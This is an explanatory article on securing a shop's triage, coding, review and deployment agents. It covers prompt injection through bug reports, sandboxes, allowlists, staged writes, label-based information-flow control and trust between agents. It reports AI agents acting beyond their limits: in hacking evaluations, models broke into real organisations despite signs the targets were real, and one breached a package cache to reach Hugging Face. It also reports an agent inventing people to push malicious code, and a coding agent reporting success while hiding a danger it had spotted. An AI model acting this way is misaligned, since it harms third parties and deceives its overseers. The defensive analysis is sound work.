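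In August, Novee Security presented similar findings at the Black Hat conference. A single untrusted bug report could compromise automated work with agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, with the default settings. According to SC Media, the possible results for Claude Code included exposed tokens and changes to the repository. An online shop can hardly be expected to notice such defaults if the companies that make the agents had left them in place.

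Official examples spread the problem further. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found unsafe setups in an example from Google and in a template from GitHub's official collection. GitHub's template inserted the model's reply to a bug report into a command, on a machine with a token that could write to the bug tracker. With only that permission, an attacker could vandalise the tracker but not change the code, so limiting a token's permissions reduces the damage even when the pipeline is badly built.

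In one *GitInject* test, a standard step had saved GitHub's token in a file on the runner, and the attack text led an agent built on OpenAI's Codex to reveal the token in a comment. The same text failed against Anthropic's agent, though a different text might succeed. Google's agent was not exposed to this attack because its setup kept the step from saving the token, which left no file for the agent to read, whatever the text said.

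The study recommends letting only the project's members and owners start the agent that exposed private repositories. That restriction works for a coding agent but not for the shop's triage agent, whose purpose is to read what strangers write. The triage agent therefore has to run on a machine that holds no valuable secrets. These include the API key used to pay for the model, which is easy to forget because every agent depends on one. Guan's demonstration against Google's agent leaked an API key of this general kind.

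These were demonstrations by researchers, so they establish that the attacks were possible but not how often criminals had used them.

### The Binance theft

Limiting an agent to a company's own staff works only if attackers can't act as staff. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026). A November report by Futurism on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

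In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal called Binance's AI tool the only new element of the attack and argued that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, a company that responded by tightening only its agents' permissions would leave most of the attackers' route open.

If the tool could reach systems that the attackers couldn't, it was a confused deputy, and narrower permissions would have limited what they gained from it. Narrower permissions would have helped less if the attackers had already stolen enough access to do everything themselves, because the tool would only have saved them time.

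The shop can't know in advance which kind of attack it will face. An agent that only employees can use should get the same narrow, short-lived tokens as one that reads strangers' bug reports, because anyone who takes over an employee's account can use that agent too.

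## Sandboxes, network limits and staged writes

A narrow token protects only services that require a token. The coding agent runs commands on a machine while it fixes the discount, and there it may find unprotected files and internet addresses that anyone can contact. To control access to these, the shop needs to isolate the agent as well as limit its permissions.

A service checks permissions when a program sends it a request, while isolation prevents the program from reaching the service at all. Isolation is not enough by itself. For example, CoSAI (the Coalition for Secure AI) mentions an agent for gym reservations that could call only certain parts of a booking system, but nothing limited whose reservation it could act on.

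A sandbox is the usual tool for isolation. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) lists uses unrelated to agents, such as running games from unknown developers and observing suspicious software.

A harness that checks tool calls can't replace a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a harness can inspect a command before it runs but can't control other programs that the command starts. If the harness approves "run the tests", the test script can do anything the user's account allows. The operating system can enforce limits on every program in the sandbox, however it started.

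### What a sandbox shares with its host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network.

| Type | How it separates the agent | What it shares | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Rules restrict ordinary programs on the host | The host's kernel and any permitted files | The whole host, if the flaw is in the kernel |
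| Container | The agent gets its own view of files and the network | The host's kernel | The whole host, if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container with gVisor | A second, smaller kernel handles the agent's requests first | The host's kernel, less directly | The host, if an attacker gets through both |
| Virtual machine | The agent gets a simulated computer with its own kernel | The hardware and the software that simulates the computer | The host, if the flaw is in that software |

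Coding agents run code that nobody has checked, so an attacker who controls an agent can attack the kernel directly. NVIDIA therefore recommends virtual machines where possible, and says the extra running time is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three of these types in use. The Claude website runs code in gVisor containers. Claude Code has an operating-system sandbox, which starts quickly and suits programmers who can judge an unusual command. Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine and is meant for office workers, most of whom can't judge such commands.

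The virtual machine caused two problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now export logs afterwards, but this doesn't provide live monitoring.

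Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test in which an off-the-shelf virtual machine failed to contain a model with strong hacking skills. A minimal virtual machine with fewer features held up better.

A virtual machine also does nothing to separate the programs inside it, so it doesn't protect agents that share a runner from one another. The shop should therefore give each agent its own sandbox. It should discard the sandbox after the job, because long-lived sandboxes accumulate private code and credentials, as NVIDIA warns.

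The sandbox also has to be in place before the agent opens the project. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user to agree before it reads those settings.

### Why an approved site can still carry data out

A sandbox with an open internet connection can still leak everything inside it. The standard remedy is an allowlist, which lets programs in the sandbox contact only the addresses on it. NVIDIA considers such limits mandatory because they make it harder to send data out or control the machine from outside. It also recommends restricting the service that looks up web addresses, since lookups can carry data out too.

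An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why even a well-trained model needs sandboxes and network limits. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have worked.

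An allowlist can let data leak even when it works as designed. Cowork can't function without contacting Anthropic's own service, so that address was on its list. An outside party reported a case in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude uploaded the user's other files to that account. The program that checked the destination let them through because the address was approved.

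Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list as a "capability grant", meaning permission for everything a program can do at that address. The company fixed this leak with a proxy, a program that forwards another program's requests. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works.

The shop has the same problem with any site where strangers can open accounts, including the one that hosts its code. An entry can also allow more than the domain it names. In GitHub's agent service, listing a domain includes all its subdomains, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. The shop should list as few sites as possible, allow only the functions the agent needs, and keep secrets out of the sandbox so that a leak exposes less.

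### GitHub's three layers

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which the company described in March 2026, combines these ideas. GitHub assumes that an agent will read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through channels meant for something else, and misuse the channels it has permission to use. The design has three layers, and each limits the damage if a layer above it fails.

- The bottom layer consists of the runner's virtual machine and several containers. Its boundaries should hold even if an attacker can run any code inside the agent's container.
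- The configuration layer determines which components start, how they connect and which container receives which token.
- The planning layer divides the job into stages and specifies what each stage may pass to the next.

The agent runs in its own container, with controlled connections to the outside. Its web traffic goes through a firewall that enforces the allowlist. Its calls to outside tools go through a gateway that starts the MCP servers and holds their credentials. Its requests to the language model go through a proxy that holds the key. The agent can therefore use all three services without holding a secret it could reveal.

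File access was harder to arrange because a coding agent needs compilers and many other programs that are already on the runner. Installing them again in the container would duplicate work and add more sites to the allowlist. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files, so it can use the compilers but can't change them. It hides the contents of selected folders by covering them with empty ones.

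The file system protection is probably the weakest part of the design. Unlike the firewall, which blocks everything that isn't listed, it hides only the folders that the engineers have selected. A secret in a folder they forgot to cover would remain readable.

### Staged writes

An agent without secrets could still flood a project with pointless bug reports, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the project. To change something, the agent submits a staged write, a request that a separate program stores and that the agent cannot carry out itself.

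After the agent exits, conventional code processes the stored requests:

1. It filters them by type. The team might allow comments and pull requests but nothing else.
2. It caps their number, for example at three pull requests per run.
3. It cleans the text by removing secrets and unwanted content, such as web addresses.

A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining requests. Because the agent has already stopped, it can't reword a refused request and try again in the same run.

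GitHub also uses an AI model to scan for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. The scan can catch things that fixed rules can't describe, but it has the usual weaknesses of AI filters.

### A hostile bug report in the shop

Suppose a stranger reports the discount fault and adds instructions to collect the shop's tokens, send them to an outside site and open 50 urgent bug reports. GitHub's service normally runs only for people with write access to the project. The shop has to remove this restriction for its triage agent, although GitHub labels doing so high risk in public projects.

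Assume that the triage agent obeys every word.

1. The agent receives a cleaned copy of the report, if the shop follows GitHub's advice. Cleaning removes control characters and links to untrusted sites, but the hostile sentences are ordinary English and remain.
2. The agent searches for tokens. The folders where they would normally be appear empty, and the credentials it uses are in other containers.
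3. It tries to contact the stranger's site. The firewall blocks the connection and logs the attempt.
4. It stages 50 bug reports, a comment with a link to the stranger's site, and a task for the coding agent. The shop allows only one label, one comment and one task per run, so the 50 reports go no further. Cleaning removes the link from the comment.
5. The separate job posts the comment and the task.

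The stranger has gained a silly comment, which is harmless, but also some influence over the task, which goes to a coding agent. That agent works in its own sandbox and can only stage a pull request, so it can't put its code into production by itself, but it may still write exactly what the stranger wanted.

### What the design costs and what it lets through

Staged writes delay feedback. A coding agent that opens its own pull request can watch the automatic tests and correct a failure at once. When writes are staged, the pull request doesn't exist until the agent has exited, so a correction needs another run. The firewall will sometimes block a page of documentation that the agent needs, and the cleaning step may remove a useful link from a comment. Somebody also has to maintain the gateway, the proxies and the lists.

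The design also changes the shop's original plan, because GitHub states that its automation cannot approve or merge pull requests. The reviewing agent could comment on a change, but a person would have to approve it.

The main gap is that a plausible but harmful pull request can get through. Suppose the coding agent corrects the discount but also weakens the login check in a way that looks like tidying. The AI scan might detect this, but the filters would let it through because the change is of a permitted type, is within the cap and contains no secret or web address. NVIDIA likewise excludes inaccurate or manipulated output from its sandbox advice and leaves it to the user.

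An agent can also do harm without exceeding its limits, by giving a serious bug the wrong label. Staged writes work best against actions that a simple rule can recognise, such as posting too many comments or making a forbidden type of change. GitHub explains why each part should help, but reports no tests of the whole design against attacks.

### Closed test environments that were open

In 2026, several AI developers found that their models had broken into real companies during tests of hacking ability. In the usual test, a model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Developers turn off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so they depend heavily on isolation to prevent harm.

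Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

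Nobody had properly checked the connection before the tests. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Irregular also tested models for Meta and Google. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) quotes Irregular as calling Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" and reports the firm's statement that it was not a sandbox escape. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's models entered three companies' servers in May. The same unchecked assumption had therefore affected tests of three developers' models.

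In September, Anthropic withdrew its initial suggestion that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. Further analysis indicated that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same session. The shop therefore shouldn't expect an agent to notice that a barrier is missing and keep to its limits anyway.

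OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. The packages came from an internal cache, which stored copies of them and could contact the internet. In July, the models being tested used previously unknown flaws in the cache to get online, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

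According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested this sandbox. An internal team had also seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. After the cache broke down in early July, security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but within days the models found another way through. Agents that were supposed to be separate could also leave messages for one another in the cache. Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, warns that email or shared documents could connect agents in the same way.

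The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had left internet access open so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. No agent broke out of the sandbox. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused it. Filters and caps would probably have let the pull request through, because coding agents routinely submit them.

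| Tests | Intended internet access | What went wrong | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google | None | The machines were online | A check of the isolation before the test |
| OpenAI's tests | Packages from an internal cache | The models broke through the cache | A second barrier that didn't depend on the cache |
| AISI's tests | Open | Agents targeted real people and projects | Limits on destinations, and live monitoring |

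The models in these incidents had instructions to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards, so the incidents don't indicate how often an ordinary coding agent would attack anybody. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions that its customers get. The isolation mistakes are more relevant to the shop, because people made them, and a connection that somebody forgot to close is also open when an agent is only fixing a bug.

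### Checking isolation before each run

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use the term "model gap" for the difference between the environment a team assumes and the one where its software runs. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.) If the two differ, even a mathematical proof that a program is safe in the assumed environment doesn't guarantee that it is safe in the real one. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that teams write down important assumptions, monitor them and record how they change. For example, a team may assume that its coding agent cannot reach production, but a change to the network could make that false.

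Looking for failures afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing them. Anthropic's first review missed some runs with internet access, including one that led to a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for more.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that no access exists, since a false claim can give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

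The shop can automate a simpler check. Before each job, a short script runs inside the agent's sandbox and tries to do four forbidden things:

- contact a website that isn't on the allowlist
- contact a production machine
- read a dummy token from each place where the shop stores real ones
- change the repository without staging the write

All four attempts must fail. The script should also contact one approved site, and that attempt must succeed. Otherwise a broken network connection could be mistaken for isolation. If any result is wrong, the job doesn't start.

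This check would probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's tests. It wouldn't have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's cache, because a script tries only the routes its author thought of. So OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the surrounding group of machines. It also restricts or replaces the services the sandbox can reach, and prevents programs inside it from changing their network limits.

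A second barrier helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each barrier is misconfigured for one job in 100. If the mistakes are unrelated, both barriers will be open for about one job in 10,000. If a single settings file controls both, one mistake can open both, and the figure stays close to one in 100.

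## Tracking untrusted text through a series of actions

Even in a well-configured sandbox, the coding agent can read private code and contact a few approved sites. Suppose it takes three actions while fixing the discount fault:

1. It reads a page on a public help forum for the shop's checkout software, where a stranger has hidden an instruction.
2. It opens a private file of next month's discount codes, which it needs for its tests.
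3. It posts a question on the forum and includes the codes.

The shop permits each of these actions. The forum is on the allowlist, the agent's token covers the file, and a programmer with a problem might well ask for help on the forum. A permission check applies to one action at a time, so every action passes. The leak comes from the combination, because the agent sent out secret data after reading a stranger's text.

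Information-flow control can catch such combinations. Each piece of data carries labels for how trusted and how secret it is, results inherit the labels of their inputs, and rules forbid certain combinations. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical version of this idea in 1976.

### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is either public or secret, or more precisely a list of who may read the data. Combined data gets the stricter label, so trusted text mixed with untrusted text is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people on both lists may read the result. If the shop's sales figures and complaints have different readers, the readers of a summary of both are:

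{owner, accountant, programmer} ∩ {accountant, programmer, support} = {accountant, programmer}

Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's context influenced its next action, so the simplest approach gives the whole context one pair of labels. For the three actions above, the labels change like this:

| Event | Labels of the new data | Labels of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An employee assigns the task | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
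| The agent reads the forum page | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| It opens the discount codes | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |
| It tries to post on the forum | None | The rule blocks the post |

The rule here comes from Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, a system that tracks labels inside a coding agent's command line. An agent may send data if either condition holds:

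recipients ⊆ permitted readers, or context = trusted

Anyone can read the forum, and the context is untrusted, so both conditions fail and the rule blocks the post. The rule would have allowed the post before the agent opened the codes. It would also have blocked the post if the agent had opened the codes first and read the forum page afterwards.

The monitor doesn't need to recognise the hidden instruction, so the rewording that defeats filters doesn't affect it. Flowsh also stores labels with files, so if the agent copies the codes into a scratch file and another session opens it a week later, the codes are still labelled secret.

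The second condition lets an employee tell the agent to send a private file to a contractor. It also allows an agent that has read only trusted text to paste private code into a public forum by mistake. The shop can remove this condition, but Kim and colleagues expect that doing so would lead to more approval requests during harmless work.

Searching outgoing messages for known secrets is an alternative that takes less work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this with an agent that sometimes had to upload a report to an approved service. Blocking the network prevented all observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. Having a separate program send approved requests for the agent restored the uploads but also allowed leaks again, because the program checked only the destination. Searching each message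 for complete lines from secret files let all the harmless uploads through, but missed two attacks that sent a secret without the rest of its line. The tests were small and used a single model.

### CaMeL

Labels can block a harmful action after hostile text has misled the agent. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also keeps the hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. If the shop used CaMeL to sort a bug report, it would work like this:

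1. A "privileged" model receives the shop's request to label the report, but not the report itself. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and fetches the report.
3. The program passes the report to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as "checkout".
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags for its source and permitted readers. The CaMeL team calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data, unlike Hardy's capabilities.
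5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

The stranger's report can change a value in the program, but it can't add a step because the program already exists when CaMeL fetches the report. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads some messages, extracts Bob's email address and writes to him. A hostile message could supply a different address without changing the plan. To prevent this, somebody has to write a policy that refuses addresses from untrusted sources. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that without policies, CaMeL doesn't check data flow.

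CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan's code into a map of possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. If the shop required an employee's approval before every release, CaMeLoT would reject a plan without that step and show the model where the plan failed. It handles loops approximately, so it may also reject some safe plans.

Setting the plan in advance suits some jobs much better than others. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains. Labelling a single report is data-independent, but fixing the discount isn't, because the file the agent needs to open next depends on the last error message. A program can include branches, but the model that writes it would have to foresee the errors.

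### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, and CaMeL is an example of one of them. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
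|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong action chosen, if the text is in the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
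| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the planner handles unseen |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

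Map-reduce would suit the triage agent. A separate model would read each report and return one category from a list, so a hostile report could affect only its own category.

The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent is a strict form of the dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model converts outside documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters, for example. This conversion would probably remove hostile instructions, but also the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such losses but don't measure them.

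### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion only modestly. Singh and Srinivasa report that it completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But Kim and colleagues note that AgentDojo's tasks don't require a command line, so this result is weak evidence of how well CaMeL would work for coding.

CaMeL can reduce task completion much more in other settings. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tested a version of it for agents that work through a screen, mouse and keyboard. It completed 18.5% of tasks on one benchmark, while their system completed 86.2%. Their system also separates trusted from untrusted content, but it lets the planner see the trusted parts of the screen. No attack on their system succeeded.

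Kim and colleagues' results are the most useful for the shop because their agent worked on a command line. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of their own 17 office and software tasks and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench. In the attack tests, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the model's output once the model has read the hostile text.

| Protection | Own tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
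|---|---|---|---|
| Open sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Sandbox with typical limits | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Every command's output labelled untrusted and secret | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh, no approvals | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |
| Flowsh, with a perfect approver | 88.2% | 67.8% | 0 of 45 |

Without approvals, Flowsh lowered the completion rate by about 35 percentage points on the team's own tasks and 16 on Terminal-Bench. Nearly all the loss on the team's tasks came from runs that combined untrusted text with secrets. The agent completed only 6 of those 27 runs, but it completed every run that involved only trusted data or only public data. The shop's coding agent also combines untrusted text with secrets, since it reads web pages and private code.

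A perfect approver recovers most of the loss. Flowsh required 1.2 approvals per completed task on the team's own set of tasks, compared with 6.7 for an open sandbox that requires approval for every action it can't guarantee to be safe. Real approvers make mistakes, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people decide better when Flowsh shows them which data is about to go where.

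Some of the blocked actions were probably safe. Flowsh treats every file that a command opens as if the command had read all of it, and gives everything from one website the same label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which all data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

Costa and colleagues reduce the problem by storing untrusted results in variables. The model can pass these variables to a tool without reading their contents, so its context stays trusted. With OpenAI's o1 model, their agent completed 16% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent under enforced rules.

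An agent blocked by a rule can also look for another way to finish its task. *APPA* (2026) supports this. In one set of tests, its agents completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks with no successful attack, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for a version of Costa and colleagues' system.

### Five guards on 252 test cases

In November 2026, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues compared labels with other kinds of guard in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*. They first tested single actions, using 132 attacks and 120 harmless tool calls from software work. The test compared four guards and a baseline with no guard.

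| Guard | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.0001 ms |
| Text patterns | 43.9% | 0% | 0.007 ms |
| Small model as judge | 100% | 98.3% | 142 ms |
| Deterministic monitor | 93.9% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Monitor decides, judge advises | 100% | 0% | 142 ms |

The text patterns were written to match known dangerous commands and missed most disguised ones. The monitor is conventional code that checks both the labels and facts such as which file a path really leads to.

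The judge's result is weak evidence about AI judges in general. A program that refused every call would have scored almost the same. The judge was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers simply asked it to answer "block" or "allow". They acknowledge that a leading model would do much better. In Anthropic's own test, its two-stage judge rarely blocked harmless calls.

The monitor's 93.9% should also be read with caution, because the same team wrote the monitor and the attacks. The figure comes from an audit in which the team removed shortcuts that relied on the test cases' own tags. They then added five rules for attacks the monitor had missed, which raised its score to 100%. The combined guard's 100% also reflects these rules, so neither perfect score measures how well the monitor would handle new attacks. The test cases were prepared tool calls, with no live agent trying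 to finish a job and no attacker adapting to the monitor. Zero false alarms in 120 calls is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The second experiment used 12 attacks and 12 harmless workflows, each with five steps.

| Policy | Attacks stopped | Harmless workflows blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each action alone | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Crude taint rule | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Trust and secrecy labels, plus the monitor's other checks | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

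"Taint" is a mark on data from an untrusted or sensitive source. The crude rule barred an agent from editing files, running tests or using the network once it had read any tainted data. This blocked 83.3% of the harmless workflows, including every one that began with outside text such as a bug report.

In one of the four attacks that the action-by-action policy missed, an agent read a secret and saved an encoded version in a notes file. A second agent read the notes and sent them to an approved site. Catching this requires labels that follow the data between agents. But two of the other three missed attacks relied on harmful files, an archive and a disguised program, which closer inspection of a single action could have caught. So only two of the 12 attacks clearly show the value of tracking a sequence of actions. The experiment is evidence that such attacks can get past checks on individual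 actions, but it has too few cases to estimate reliably how often they would.

The labels blocked no harmless workflows partly because the system could relax them. After an agent summarised a bug report, its context moved from "untrusted" to an intermediate level called "derived". At this level the agent could edit files and run isolated tests, but not use the network or run arbitrary commands.

### Who may relabel data as safe

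A summary can repeat a hostile instruction. If the shop used the "derived" level, a misleading summary couldn't make the coding agent send secrets out, but it could still lead the agent to weaken the login check. But if the shop never relaxed a label, no fix based on a customer's report could count as trusted. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists principled rules for relaxing labels among the field's open challenges.

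Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted, and declassification allows more people to read secret data. A system should keep the two separate. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a formal language for agents in which endorsing a secret password doesn't make it public. In this language, an endorsement also has no effect if untrusted data determined whether it happened, so a stranger can't get text endorsed by steering the agent to the endorsement step.

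Asking a second model whether the data is safe doesn't solve the problem, because the model has to read the data and an attacker could word it to persuade the model. Seip and colleagues describe an agent that needs a Python package for printing coloured text and finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. In their system, a component that hasn't seen the name works out the expected answer from trusted sources, and conventional code compares the two. An attacker can make this check fail but can't make it accept a name they chose. The method works only when a trusted source can supply the answer, and one rarely can when the data is a customer's description of a new bug.

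*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) also has conventional code decide what to release. A model may propose a value, but only trusted code can release it, and only in a narrow form such as a file path or an item from a fixed list. Free-text explanations remain untrusted. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets models veto a release or pass the decision to someone else, but never approve a release.

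Strict checks can also reject harmless data. In a small experiment, Singh and Srinivasa allowed an agent to publish only an exact, pre-approved text. This stopped both attacks but rejected two harmless reports that differed only in formatting. A version that ignored formatting accepted both reports and still stopped the attacks.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) warns that a tracking system is only as good as the trust labels on the data its tools return. If the shop marks its whole repository as trusted, a hostile comment merged last year is trusted too.

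The shop's conventional code can endorse the triage agent's choice of category, because every category on the list is harmless as an instruction, even if the agent picks the wrong one. The customer's description should stay untrusted unless an employee rewrites it, and only an employee should be able to declassify the discount codes. The coding agent's change inherits the untrusted label from the description, so approving it for release is also an endorsement. The reviewing agent can reject the change but shouldn't endorse it, because it is a model and reads the text it would be endorsing.

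## Trust between agents

Three of the shop's four agents start from another agent's output. The coding agent gets a task from the triage agent, the reviewing agent gets a pull request from the coding agent, and the deployment agent gets an approved change. One agent trusts another when it acts on the other's message without checking it. Some trust is unavoidable, because a coding agent that investigated every bug report from scratch would make the triage agent pointless. But a message can go wrong in several ways, and each needs a different check.

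| Question | How a task from the triage agent could fail | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message really from that agent? | Another program sends a task in the triage agent's name | A cryptographic signature |
| Is its content true? | The task blames the login code for the discount fault, but the login code is fine | A test or log that the sender doesn't control |
| May the sender ask for this? | The task asks for a weaker login check | A rule about which requests each agent may make |

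ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, having agents prove their identity whenever they call one another, and refusing any agent that isn't on a register. This keeps impostors out, but it doesn't ensure that a genuine agent's messages are safe to act on, because a triage agent deceived by a bug report still signs its messages with a valid key.

Proof of identity may even make a bad message more persuasive. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested orchestrators, which are agents that hand out work to other agents. Each orchestrator could use four agents, one of which had a harmful goal, and saw a label for each, such as its model's name. Adding proof that the labels were genuine increased the harm score in all three harnesses. The evidence is weak because the test used one model and the increases ranged from 0.2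 to 6.5 points. Hiding the labels improved most other measures but slightly raised the harm score in two of the three harnesses.

### Injected instructions in a colleague's report

An injected instruction is harder to recognise once another agent has repeated it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, demonstrated this on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. In the main test, a user asked the team to open a web page prepared by an attacker. The page contained text that looked like an error message. The agent that read the page passed this on as its own report of what had happened, and the team then ran the attacker's program.

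Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content agents work on, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which a team of agents uses to decide what to do next. The attack worked because the frameworks let an attacker's text pass from data into metadata. The researchers call the agent that read this text a confused deputy, because the orchestrator trusted its report and could not tell that an attacker had written it.

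The researchers ran each variant of the attack ten times, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Averaged across models, the attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Ordinary prompt injections succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran a malicious program when the user directly asked it to, but multi-agent systems built on it often ran one after another agent's report.

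One agent's refusal didn't always protect the team. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code. It then reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the danger, and the orchestrator told it to run the program.

Newer models can still act on harmful input from other agents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) found that all 18 models tested carried out a harmful request from another agent, including models that had refused the same request when it came by other routes. Mao and colleagues tested 2026 models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the orchestrator acted on a harmful agent's response in 72% of cases on average, even when another agent contradicted it. The contradiction helped much more if it came early. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed its decision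 before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

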